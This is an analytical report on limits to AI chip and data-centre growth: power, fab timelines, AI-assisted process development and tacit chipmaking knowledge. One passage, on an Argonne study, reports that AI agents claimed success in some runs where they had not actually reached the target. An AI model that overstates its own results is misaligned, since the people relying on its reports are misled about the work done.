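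Nvidia also sees a shortage of sites. Kress told analysts that land, power and building shells were critical, and that help with these would probably be among Nvidia's top priorities in supporting customers. Nvidia already guarantees the rent on some cloud companies' data centres. At the end of October, its maximum exposure on all its infrastructure guarantees was $118 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). Nvidia would have little reason to take that risk unless some customers would otherwise have nowhere to put its chips. Money is part of the problem. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Kress also said many of these companies are growing faster than their finances can support.

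Yet on the same call Kress said demand still exceeded supply and Nvidia was working to get more wafers, packaging and substrates, the layers that connect a packaged chip to its circuit board. The company's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year contracts for memory. Nvidia would have been taking a serious risk by promising to buy so much more if its customers had been running out of places to install accelerators.

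In November, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned chipmakers that several of them were planning around orders from the same few AI developers, even though there is a limit to how fast the industry can deploy new data centres, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. He accepted that supply was still behind demand, so his warning concerns later years.

In late 2026, the supply of chips probably still limited the largest American cloud companies more than data centres or electricity did. Smaller companies were more likely to lack a site with power or the credit to build one. A long pause in grid connections in Texas could change this for 2027, and the first sign would be developers there postponing chip deliveries.

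### Different answers for different places and sites

Companies can ship accelerators to wherever electricity is ready, so a local shortage of power reduces the world's total computing capacity only when nowhere else can take the chips in time. If Texas has no room, developers may send their chips elsewhere. Tim Woodruff of Modo suggests that newer cloud companies might push harder on projects connected to the Midwestern and Californian grids. Patel says data centres are going up much faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, although more than 70% of AI data centres are still in the United States.

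China is different because governments restrict which chips can go there. A Chinese developer may have plenty of electricity and still be short of advanced accelerators. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and assumed it would ship none in the next quarter.

National totals can also hide shortages. Suppose one company has power for 3 gigawatts and chips for 2, while another has power for 1 gigawatt and chips for 2. Together they have 4 gigawatts of each, so neither appears short, but they can run only 3 gigawatts unless one sells chips or space to the other. A forecaster can catch this by comparing power and chips for each company or region before adding up the results.

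Very large training sites face the power limit first. A gigawatt site needs about 1.25 gigawatts from one grid connection or one cluster of generators, and thousands of workers have to travel there. Seventeen smaller sites could house the same accelerators and draw just under 75 megawatts each, the level at which ERCOT stopped its approvals (the governor's audit covers smaller sites too). Small sites work well for answering users' requests because each group of chips can work alone. A single training run needs its chips close together, so a developer could struggle to find a gigawatt in one place for its largest model even if the world had enough electricity for all its new accelerators.

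## Estimating what cheap engineering labour would speed up

The timetables for fabs, lithography machines and data centres so far assume that people do the engineering. If AI systems did it faster and more cheaply, some steps would get shorter and others would take as long as before. To estimate the overall effect, a forecaster lists the steps on the *critical path*, the chain of steps in which any delay postpones the finish. The next task is to judge what share of that time is thinking work, such as design, planning, analysis and paperwork. If that share is p, and AI makes the work s times faster, then:

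speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the fraction of the original time that remains. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only part of the work can run faster.

The example is a US fab that takes 48 months from approval to first sales, as in the slow case for a fab approved in January 2027. The table counts only the months each stage adds to the total, leaving out overlaps. The figures for thinking work are invented. They add up to 12 of the 48 months, so p = 0.25.

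| Stage | Months added | Thinking work | Months added if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 12 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Shell | 12 | 1 | 11.1 |
| Cleanroom | 9 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Tool delivery and installation | 12 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Qualification | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 37.2 |

The fab opens about 11 months early, a speed-up of 1.29. The result depends much more on p than on s.

| p | Speed-up if s = 10 | Months needed | Months needed if thinking took no time |
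|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.82 | 26.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.08 | 15.6 | 12.0 |

If p is 0.25, even infinitely fast engineers would save only another 1.2 months. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating p than into guessing how fast AI will become.

The quantity p is a share of calendar time, and the most common mistake is to estimate it from payroll or working hours. An engineer who redesigns a pipe layout while concrete hardens is not on the critical path, so making her ten times faster would not open the fab any sooner.

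Shortening one chain of steps can also make another chain critical. If the air permit took the full year the law allows, the first stage would still last 12 months however fast the design went. The project would then take 41.7 months, and the speed-up would fall to 1.15.

Finally, building each fab faster gives only a one-time increase in capacity unless companies also start more fabs each year. If capacity is growing by 14% a year and every new fab opens 11 months earlier, capacity ends up about an eighth higher than it would have been, then keeps growing at 14% a year.

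### A Samsung engineer's estimate

Coleman, in *John Coleman's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimated the effect on growth directly. He works at a Samsung fab in the United States, where he builds AI systems for manufacturing. He supposes that AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below would then grow by 16.8–18.2% a year, he guesses, instead of the 14% that the industry association SEMI projects. After three years:

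14% a year: 1.14³ ≈ 1.48

16.8% a year: 1.168³ ≈ 1.59

18.2% a year: 1.182³ ≈ 1.65

After three years, the world would have 8–11% more advanced capacity than without the AI, or would reach the same capacity six to eight months sooner. Coleman's 20–30% increase is in the growth rate. Reading it as 20–30% more chips overstates the gain more than twofold.

Coleman is 70–80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks. He is much less sure what AI will be able to do, and he calls the 20–30% figure a guess, partly because companies keep the data that would improve it secret. He used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, heavily in his research and writing, though he says he checked every line. At least one error remains. He correctly gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a year in two places, but gives it as 65 a quarter in two others. This does not affect his growth estimate, which he does not calculate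 from the number of machines.

He also thinks AI could save three to six months on construction that takes 18 to 38 months. If the smaller saving applies to the shorter project, AI saves 16–17% of the time. With s = 10 in the formula, that roughly implies a p of 0.18 and a speed-up of 1.2, so his estimate for construction is slightly more pessimistic than the example above.

His growth rates cover all advanced chips, so a forecaster can't apply them to AI chips alone. AI's growing share of N3 wafers would by itself raise AI capacity by about 50% in 2027.

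### Waiting for wafers

Coleman expects so little acceleration mainly because fabs have to learn from real wafers, which take a long time to make. On older processes (40 nanometres and above), a batch of wafers went through 200 to 500 steps. At 16 nanometres and below, it may go through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*. Coleman says that a single wafer can take months to finish and that a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only in volume production, when a fab processes around a thousand wafers a day. The sensors may also miss the cause of a defect, in which case analysing their data won't reveal it.

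Engineers therefore adjust the process, wait for wafers, measure them and adjust again. Coleman says this has historically taken the most advanced fabs one to two years.

He lists several other waits that faster thinking would not shorten. New equipment goes through *burn-in*, weeks or months of running to reveal faults that appear only with time. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including its installation in the fab. The wait for wafers matters more than the wait for concrete because it recurs with every experiment. A month for concrete is only 2% of a 48-month project, and builders can do other work while it hardens.

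An invented example shows how much the number of experiments matters. Suppose a fab needs six rounds of experiments to reach its planned yield, and each round takes ten weeks of processing and four weeks of analysis:

today: 6 × (10 + 4) = 84 weeks

analysis ten times faster: 6 × (10 + 0.4) ≈ 62 weeks

the same, with half as many rounds: 3 × (10 + 0.4) ≈ 31 weeks

Faster analysis alone gives a speed-up of 1.35. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve their number, the speed-up would be 2.7. A forecaster who counts all wafer processing as fixed in the formula leaves out this second gain.

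This is the weakest point in Coleman's argument. He says he would change his mind if AI could predict yield accurately without physical wafers, which he considers implausible because too many steps interact. But a simulation would be useful long before it could replace every wafer. One that halved the number of rounds would be enough to produce the result in the last line of the example.

He may also underestimate how fast suppliers can expand. He assumes that output of 65 EUV machines a year would be hard to raise quickly, and says that more than 200 within two years would change his mind. ASML's plans don't depend on the kind of AI he imagines, and they already imply about 110 in 2028.

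### The Lam Research experiment

The best controlled evidence on whether AI can reduce the number of experiments comes from Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition machines. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), engineers and algorithms competed to develop the same process for etching a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film at the lowest cost.

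The players chose *recipes*, combinations of settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. A simulator calibrated with existing data returned measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for machine time. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best senior engineer met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

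The algorithms used *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They were given no information about etching and began with 32 random recipes. The researchers ran each of three algorithms 100 times and stopped any run whose cost reached $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

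Engineers and algorithms did better together. The engineers progressed quickly at first but slowed down near the target, where several measurements had to be right at once. The researchers therefore gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half of what the engineer spent alone. At the earliest handover tried, every algorithm still did worse than the engineer in more than half of its runs. When the handover came later than the best point, the engineer's extra experiments added more to the cost than they saved.

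Halving the cost may not save much time, though. At those prices, $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches, if the winner tested four recipes per batch, the engineers' average. The algorithms tested only one per batch. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer spent $20,000 of the $52,000 on 16 recipes in four batches. The remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 of the algorithm's recipes in 16 batches, making 20 batches in total instead of 21. If a batch takes the same time whatever its size, combining the two saves wafers but little time. An algorithm that proposed several good recipes at once would avoid this problem.

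The experiment also covered only one of the hundreds of steps in chipmaking. The researchers found the best handover point by comparing the results afterwards, whereas a real development team would have to choose it in advance. Lam said in a 2023 press release, *AI for IC process technology development*, that it was applying the lessons to its own development work. That shows the company took the result seriously, but not how much the method saves on real wafers.

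### Experiments since 2023

Later researchers have tried to supply the knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) worked with one of the Lam researchers from the 2023 study on *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*. They trained one neural network to imitate an etching machine and a second to work backwards from the desired result to the settings. They then corrected the second network using feedback from a simulated machine. It met the target after five rounds, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combination of engineer and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer.

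The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Gu and colleagues took the 20 and the 84 from the earlier study and did not run all the methods on the same simulator. The 84 also appears to count recipes, and an engineer can test several in one batch. Most importantly, the five rounds don't count the examples used to train the first network. Those were synthetic, but a fab developing a new process would have to make at least some of them on real wafers.

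Language models can apply general knowledge of chemistry and physics to a process they have no data on. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States with two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5. The models had to find exposure times for *atomic layer deposition*, which builds up a thin film by exposing the wafer to two chemicals in turn. Each exposure had to be long enough for growth to level off, but no longer.

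The agents needed between 5 and 26 experiments on average, depending on the process and the starting guess. They reported success in all but one run, but some of those reports were wrong. When both chemicals reacted slowly and the first guess was far too short, the GPT-5 agent stopped at an average of 86% of full growth. The task was also much easier than etching, with only two settings to adjust, compared with eleven in Gu and colleagues' etching task. The reactor was simulated, and no engineers attempted the same task for comparison. Newer models may do better, but a fab would still need to check their results independently before relying on them.

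*VPEvolve* (2026) extends the approach from adjusting settings to writing rules. The shapes a lithography machine prints on a wafer differ slightly from those on the mask, so engineers distort the mask to compensate. They write rules for these distortions and add new ones when they find places that print badly. Bayesian optimisation can adjust only the settings that engineers chose in advance, whereas a language model can propose new rules. The system gives the model process manuals and tools for examining the chip layout. Commercial software provides feedback on each attempt, which avoids the wait for a wafer.

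All three studies suggest that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed for a single step. None shows that this reduction carries over to a sequence of more than a thousand linked steps on real wafers, where Coleman expects the difficulty.

### More computing power from existing factories

The construction formula leaves out fabs that are already running. If AI helped a fab raise its yield from 70% to 85% (invented figures), the fab would supply 21% more working chips from the same wafers. That is about twice the three-year gain that Coleman's growth rates imply. But a fab can make this gain only once, and a fab already at 95% yield could gain at most about 5%. N3 is several years old, so it probably has less room to improve than a new process.

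AI could therefore help more during ramp-up. In the earlier example, a fab with an 18-month ramp-up made about 80,000 wafers in its first 12 months. Halving the ramp-up to nine months would raise that to 150,000. For AI to achieve this, it would have to reduce the number of experiments as well as speed up the analysis, and the remaining machines would have to arrive sooner.

Lithography machines may have room to improve too. Making them 10% faster on average would raise the 2030 ceiling on AI capacity more than a further 30% rise in ASML's shipments would. AI might achieve some of this speedup through better scheduling and maintenance, but it could not remove the time it takes light to expose each wafer.

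Better chip designs could have a larger effect than anything in Coleman's estimate, which deliberately leaves them out. Most chip design is digital work, so its p should be much higher than that of a construction project. Suppose designers raise computing power per wafer by 30% a year. If AI increased that rate to 35%, the same wafers would provide 12% more computing power after three years than they would at 30%, slightly more than the top of Coleman's range. Increasing the rate to 60% would provide 86% more.

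The assumption that designers can keep finding improvements of this size is weak. Some past gains came from using fewer bits for each number, and designers can't keep halving the bits for long. Each new design also has to pass through the fab before anyone can use it, so the first gains would arrive many months after the AI. Still, AI may speed up growth in computing power per wafer far more than growth in the number of wafers, so a forecast should estimate the two separately.

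### Robots and self-expanding industry

Coleman does not expect humanoid robots to change his estimate much. Machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would want months of testing first. Technicians are in short supply, but training one takes from a few weeks to two years, which he thinks is quicker than building millions of robots.

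Coleman asks what robots would add to fabs much like today's. The more radical argument is that robots could build the fabs, the machines inside them and more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that robot hardware is already good enough.

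Binder's calculation uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also make their workers, the economy could reinvest most of its output in further growth. Assuming no new technology, he finds that output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

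Even Binder expects a slow start, because the economy would begin with hardly any autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make them. He estimates that total production would take several years to double and that electricity generation would take about four years. His disagreement with Coleman, whose estimate covers two to three years, is therefore mostly about what happens afterwards.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. New robot factories take at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Precision gears are the scarcest parts, and current gear production would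 limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Binder expects annual production of robots of all types to reach tens of millions within a few years. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that this is optimistic for humanoids, although Denain and Rivière assume that people still manage the expansion and do most of the work. They also point out that robot gears need micrometre precision and no cleanroom. Chips need nanometre precision, so the supply of robots is a poor guide to how fast chipmaking could expand.

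Forethought, a research organisation, expects even faster growth in the long run. In its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build and run factories without people, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week and how natural resources would limit growth.

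The growth speeds up because manufacturers learn as they produce more. *the industrial explosion*, a forum version of the argument, collects historical figures for how many times production had to double before costs halved. The range was 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries and 1 to 10 for chemicals. From such figures it concludes that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

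If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, growth would become infinite after six years, so a physical limit must slow it before then.

These learning curves are the weakest part of Forethought's argument. They come from industries in which production usually took years to double, so engineers also had years to do research and learn from mistakes. If production doubled in a few months, a fab would have to expand before the wafers from its last experiment were finished. A reader of the forum version objected that the curves should differ for workers of different intelligence. More capable AI might learn more from each wafer, but it would still have to wait for the wafer to be finished. Weekly doubling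 would therefore need a different way of making chips, perhaps the atom-by-atom assembly of the third phase.

The history of chipmaking gives another reason for caution. For decades, the industry has used better computers to design and make better chips. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the industry has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth rate has not kept rising. The paper adds that AI may differ because it could replace much more human labour. Binder's argument depends on this difference, so the history does not refute it.

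Binder's averages are more questionable for chips. The 2017 tables predate the use of EUV machines in volume production, and even with 402 industries they don't show individual companies such as ASML. To double the world's stock of EUV machines during 2030, ASML would have to ship about six times the 110 assumed for that year. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely slow growth, but a higher price would not shorten the months-long process of making each machine and its mirrors.

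Binder also considers the case where AI cannot do every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly. It works much less well for specialised work such as making the mirrors in EUV machines, which displaced workers or robots could take over only as fast as the present specialists could teach what they know.

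## Finding out how much chipmaking knowledge is undocumented

How fast specialists can teach newcomers depends partly on how much of their knowledge is written down. A newcomer to chipmaking, such as Elon Musk, lacks both TSMC's secret documents and undocumented knowledge. TSMC itself, or software with access to all its records, lacks only the undocumented knowledge.

### Four kinds of undocumented knowledge

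| Kind | Example in a fab | How it could pass to others |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | A technician knows that one etching machine needs a few dummy wafers after standing idle, but the manual leaves this out | Someone asks her and writes it down |
| Perception and manual skill | An engineer recognises a failing pump by its sound | Practice beside someone who can do it |
| Scattered | A supplier has changed a cleaning chemical, the etching team has seen a small drift and the lithography team has seen faulty lines, but nobody has connected the three | Teams and suppliers compare what they know |
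| Undiscovered | The length of a cooling hose affects the wafers, and nobody has noticed | Experiments, or an exact copy of the whole set-up |

The hose is a real case from Intel, where its length once had a catastrophic effect on a process. The other examples are invented.

People often call all four kinds tacit knowledge, although nobody knows an undiscovered fact. The table includes undiscovered facts because a fab can depend on them. For example, a fab may make good wafers because its hoses happen to be the right length. If a copy of the fab has hoses of a different length and fails, the engineers cannot explain why. Once someone notices that hose length matters, the fact becomes unwritten knowledge, and once someone writes it in the manual, it becomes documented knowledge.

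Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) wrote in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that the development of many chipmaking steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science". They did not estimate how many. Engineers understand the individual steps better today, but a process now has many more of them.

### The laser builders

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, according to Collins (2001). His best-known summary of it is that we can know more than we can tell. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, found the classic evidence for it in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of laser builders.

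The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, and in the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or staff from a laboratory with a working laser. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that no one succeeded when the informant was only a "middle man".

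Even direct contact often failed the first time, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One researcher told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. A Canadian scientist realised only from earlier experience that another laboratory's laser depended on a property of its transformer then thought unimportant. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise shape it believed they needed, but electrodes filed roughly by hand worked at another laboratory, and aluminium banister rail worked at an American one.

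Most of these examples involve undiscovered facts rather than skills that cannot be described. Once someone knew that a banister rail would do, they could have passed it on in a single sentence. The failures were also partly due to secrecy, because authors deliberately left details out of their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

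A later article was a fairer test, because it gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build from it, but first phoned its authors to check the dimensions, and then changed the electrode material from aluminium to graphite. Collins published before the result was known.

Collins also made a stronger claim, that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down even in principle. For example, a pupil solving an equation must already know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print. The laser study cannot establish this stronger claim, and he concedes that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser without help. A forecaster needs only the weaker result that instructions can look complete to both writer and reader and still lack something essential.

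### What learning curves measure

Economists have used chipmakers' costs to look for know-how. When a memory chip first goes into production, as much as 90% of output may be faulty, but this can fall below 10% as the maker gains experience. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers 32 firms that sold DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% on average each time a firm's experience doubled, with estimates for individual chip generations ranging from 10% to 27%.

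Their measure of experience includes other firms' output. An additional chip made by a competitor taught a firm about 0.3 times as much as one of its own. Take an invented firm that has made 10 million chips while its competitors have made 40 million:

experience = 10 million + 0.3 × 40 million = 22 million

If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of experience, then cost is proportional to experience to the power of −0.32. The table shows what happens next in three cases.

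| What happens next | Experience | Fall in the firm's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes 10 million more | 32 million | 11% |
| Competitors make 10 million more | 25 million | 4% |
| Everyone's total output doubles | 44 million | 20% |

Applying the whole 20% when only the firm's own output doubles is a common mistake, and so is concluding that firms learn mostly from themselves. A firm learns less from each chip a competitor makes than from each of its own, but competitors make so many chips that they account for 12 million of the 22 million in this example.

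The formula is unreliable for newcomers because Irwin and Klenow's data cover companies that were already selling memory chips. Those companies had staff, machines and a process that produced sellable chips. Under the formula, a firm that had made nothing would start with 0.3 × 50 million = 15 million, and its cost would be only 13% above the established firm's.

How the knowledge travelled is also unclear. Engineers may have changed jobs, talked to each other or sold licences, and Irwin and Klenow say they cannot tell from their results which of these happened. They found that firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, and saw no sign that partners in joint ventures learned more from each other than other firms did. This makes it harder to argue that production know-how passes only between close colleagues. Learning within a firm may just as well have come from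 better manuals, so a steep learning curve does not show how much knowledge is undocumented.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because Irwin and Klenow had no cost data and inferred costs from prices and market shares. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, accounts for firms that make several products and finds less learning. Studies also disagree on whether experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect in only two of seven generations, whereas Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found one across generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip. If little carries over, an established chipmaker's lead is less secure than its years of experience suggest.

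Hatch and Mowery (1998) concluded in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that fabs improve their yields through deliberate work to find and fix problems, not as a by-product of making more wafers. When a fab introduces a new process, engineers leave existing processes to debug it, which slows learning on the existing ones. A forecast that derives yields from wafer counts alone will therefore be too optimistic for a fab that is short of engineers.

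### Moving a process to another site

Hatch and Mowery also found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it, so the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process to a production fab. Companies did better when the two sites were close together and had the same equipment.

Intel took the second of these to an extreme. For its 1-micron generation, it let each new fab make changes, including different equipment. The later fabs repeated much of the first one's learning, and for the 0.8-micron generation it took about a year for yields to match. From the 0.5-micron generation on, Intel used a method it called *Copy Exactly*. Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They compared the sites at four levels:

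- the gases, temperatures, pressures and power going into each machine;
- the result of each process step, such as the thickness of a film;
- test structures that combine several steps; and
- the finished chips.

If one level did not match, engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else. Two new fabs then started with the same yields as the original site. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, the engineers had few differences to check and traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe.

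Intel's Copy Exactly method can transfer undiscovered knowledge without documents or experts, because that knowledge is built into the equipment. A copied hose has the right length whether or not anyone knows that the length matters. But the method requires full access to a working fab, and even a careful copy can miss something. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, but the copy failed and the group could not explain why. Intel's results compare different generations of technology before and after it adopted the method, so other improvements may have contributed. Intel warned against using the method to develop new processes, because engineers need freedom to change things during development.

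TSMC relied more visibly on people, training American recruits in its Taiwanese fabs and sending experienced staff from Taiwan to help start its first Arizona fab. Rick Cassidy, then head of the company's American business, said in an October 2024 webinar that yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a participant. In January 2025, TSMC officially said only that the yields were comparable.

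Either version shows that TSMC can reproduce its yields abroad. The visiting engineers' contribution is still unclear, because the fab also had TSMC's recipes, software and suppliers. Engineers had also found many of the process's hidden problems already, while it was in production in Taiwan. The second Arizona fab could be more informative. If it matches Taiwanese yields with far fewer visitors, then either the American staff learned much of what the visitors knew or TSMC wrote it down.

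Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM and sent more than 100 engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. IBM developed the process in a research laboratory and no longer runs fabs of its own. Its researchers can teach Rapidus how to make a working transistor, but they have never run this process at high yield on thousands of wafers a day, so Rapidus has to discover much of that itself. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that test transistors from its pilot line in Hokkaido worked, and it planned mass production for 2027. The working transistors are good evidence that the research know-how moved to Japan, but they give little indication of when the fab will reach a profitable yield.

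### The Chinese EUV prototype

China has tried to obtain know-how without the owner's help. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine completed in early 2025 in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for the first chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

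The two people said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This is the strongest reported evidence that people carry knowledge about EUV that outsiders can't get from documents. But we can't tell from it how much of this knowledge was undocumented, because ASML has many confidential manuals, and an engineer who remembers what a manual contains can pass that on to people who can't get the manual itself.

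Besides their memories, the engineers had parts from older ASML machines, which the project bought second-hand, and components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera above each desk films them, and those who succeed earn a bonus. The films record some of the manual skill involved, but learning how a part fits together is much easier than making a new one to the same precision.

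The main gap is the mirrors, which ASML gets from Zeiss. The Chinese team has struggled to obtain comparable ones. A Chinese optics institute got the light through the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. To speed up that work, the institute has offered researchers uncapped salaries.

By August 2026 the machine still had not produced a chip (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China claimed further progress in October, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, judged that it was still far behind. ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype in 2001 to the first commercially available chips in 2019. The Chinese target dates are only for the first working chips, so they cannot be compared directly with ASML's timetable. If the project does move faster than ASML did, experienced recruits would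 explain some of the difference, and salvaged parts, state money and knowing that the approach works could explain the rest.

Even after making working chips with EUV, China would still be a long way from producing a supply of EUV machines. It has only just begun producing its own machines for an older lithography technology, immersion DUV, for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026). James puts the planned output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. A forecaster who adds Chinese EUV machines to the world total from the year of the first working chip would therefore add them too early.

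### Stolen documents at TSMC

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to 10 years in prison for taking trade secrets. He had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment, and wanted to help his new employer win more orders from TSMC. The court found that he got confidential material through friendships with former colleagues and photographed and copied it, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). In July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and one other former employee, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

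The material included information on etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji reports that Chen had worked in a TSMC yield department and that he photographed more than ten documents from screens after colleagues logged in remotely.

So a small number of documents can be valuable, even at the most advanced node. But Chen already knew how TSMC worked and his employer already made etching machines, so both could use information that would mean little to a beginner. The case doesn't show whether anyone could run the process from those documents. TSMC said during the investigation that the secrets had not reached any third party and that Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was not a competitor, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade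 secrets case* (2026).

In a separate case, prosecutors in July charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for use in China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). If the charge is true, he thought he needed the documents as well as his own experience.

Court cases, though, make documents look more important than they are, because prosecutors can count photographs and copied files but can rarely prove what an engineer remembered and told a new employer. Accounts of recruitment, such as the one from Shenzhen, have the opposite bias, because they come from people with reason to stress how much the recruits mattered.

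### Is tacit knowledge just a name for what is left over?

When a new fab disappoints, people can easily blame missing tacit knowledge, and that explanation is hard to disprove. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. The laser study does rule out cost and lack of equipment as alternative explanations, since the parts were cheap and ordinary laser laboratories already had most of the equipment, but it does not rule out secrecy.

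Chipmaking cases are harder to interpret because a fab can be short of several things at once. The idea that a lack of undocumented know-how is holding a fab back becomes testable if a forecaster states in advance what results to expect under each explanation.

| What is missing | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Know-how held by people | Yields rise after experienced engineers arrive, with the same machines and documents |
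| Secret documents | Yields rise once the staff get the full manuals, without any visitors |
| Machines | The same staff reach normal yields at a better-equipped site |
| Money | New funding solves the problem without outside experts or restricted equipment |
| Suppliers | The fab makes good chips with imported parts but not with local ones |
| Undiscovered facts | The original site's engineers cannot fix the problem either, but an exact copy of their set-up works |

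TSMC's first Arizona fab fits the first row only loosely. It met its revised schedule after technicians arrived from Taiwan, but the same number of less experienced workers might have helped almost as much. A better test would compare two crews of the same size installing the same machine, one with experience of it and one without.

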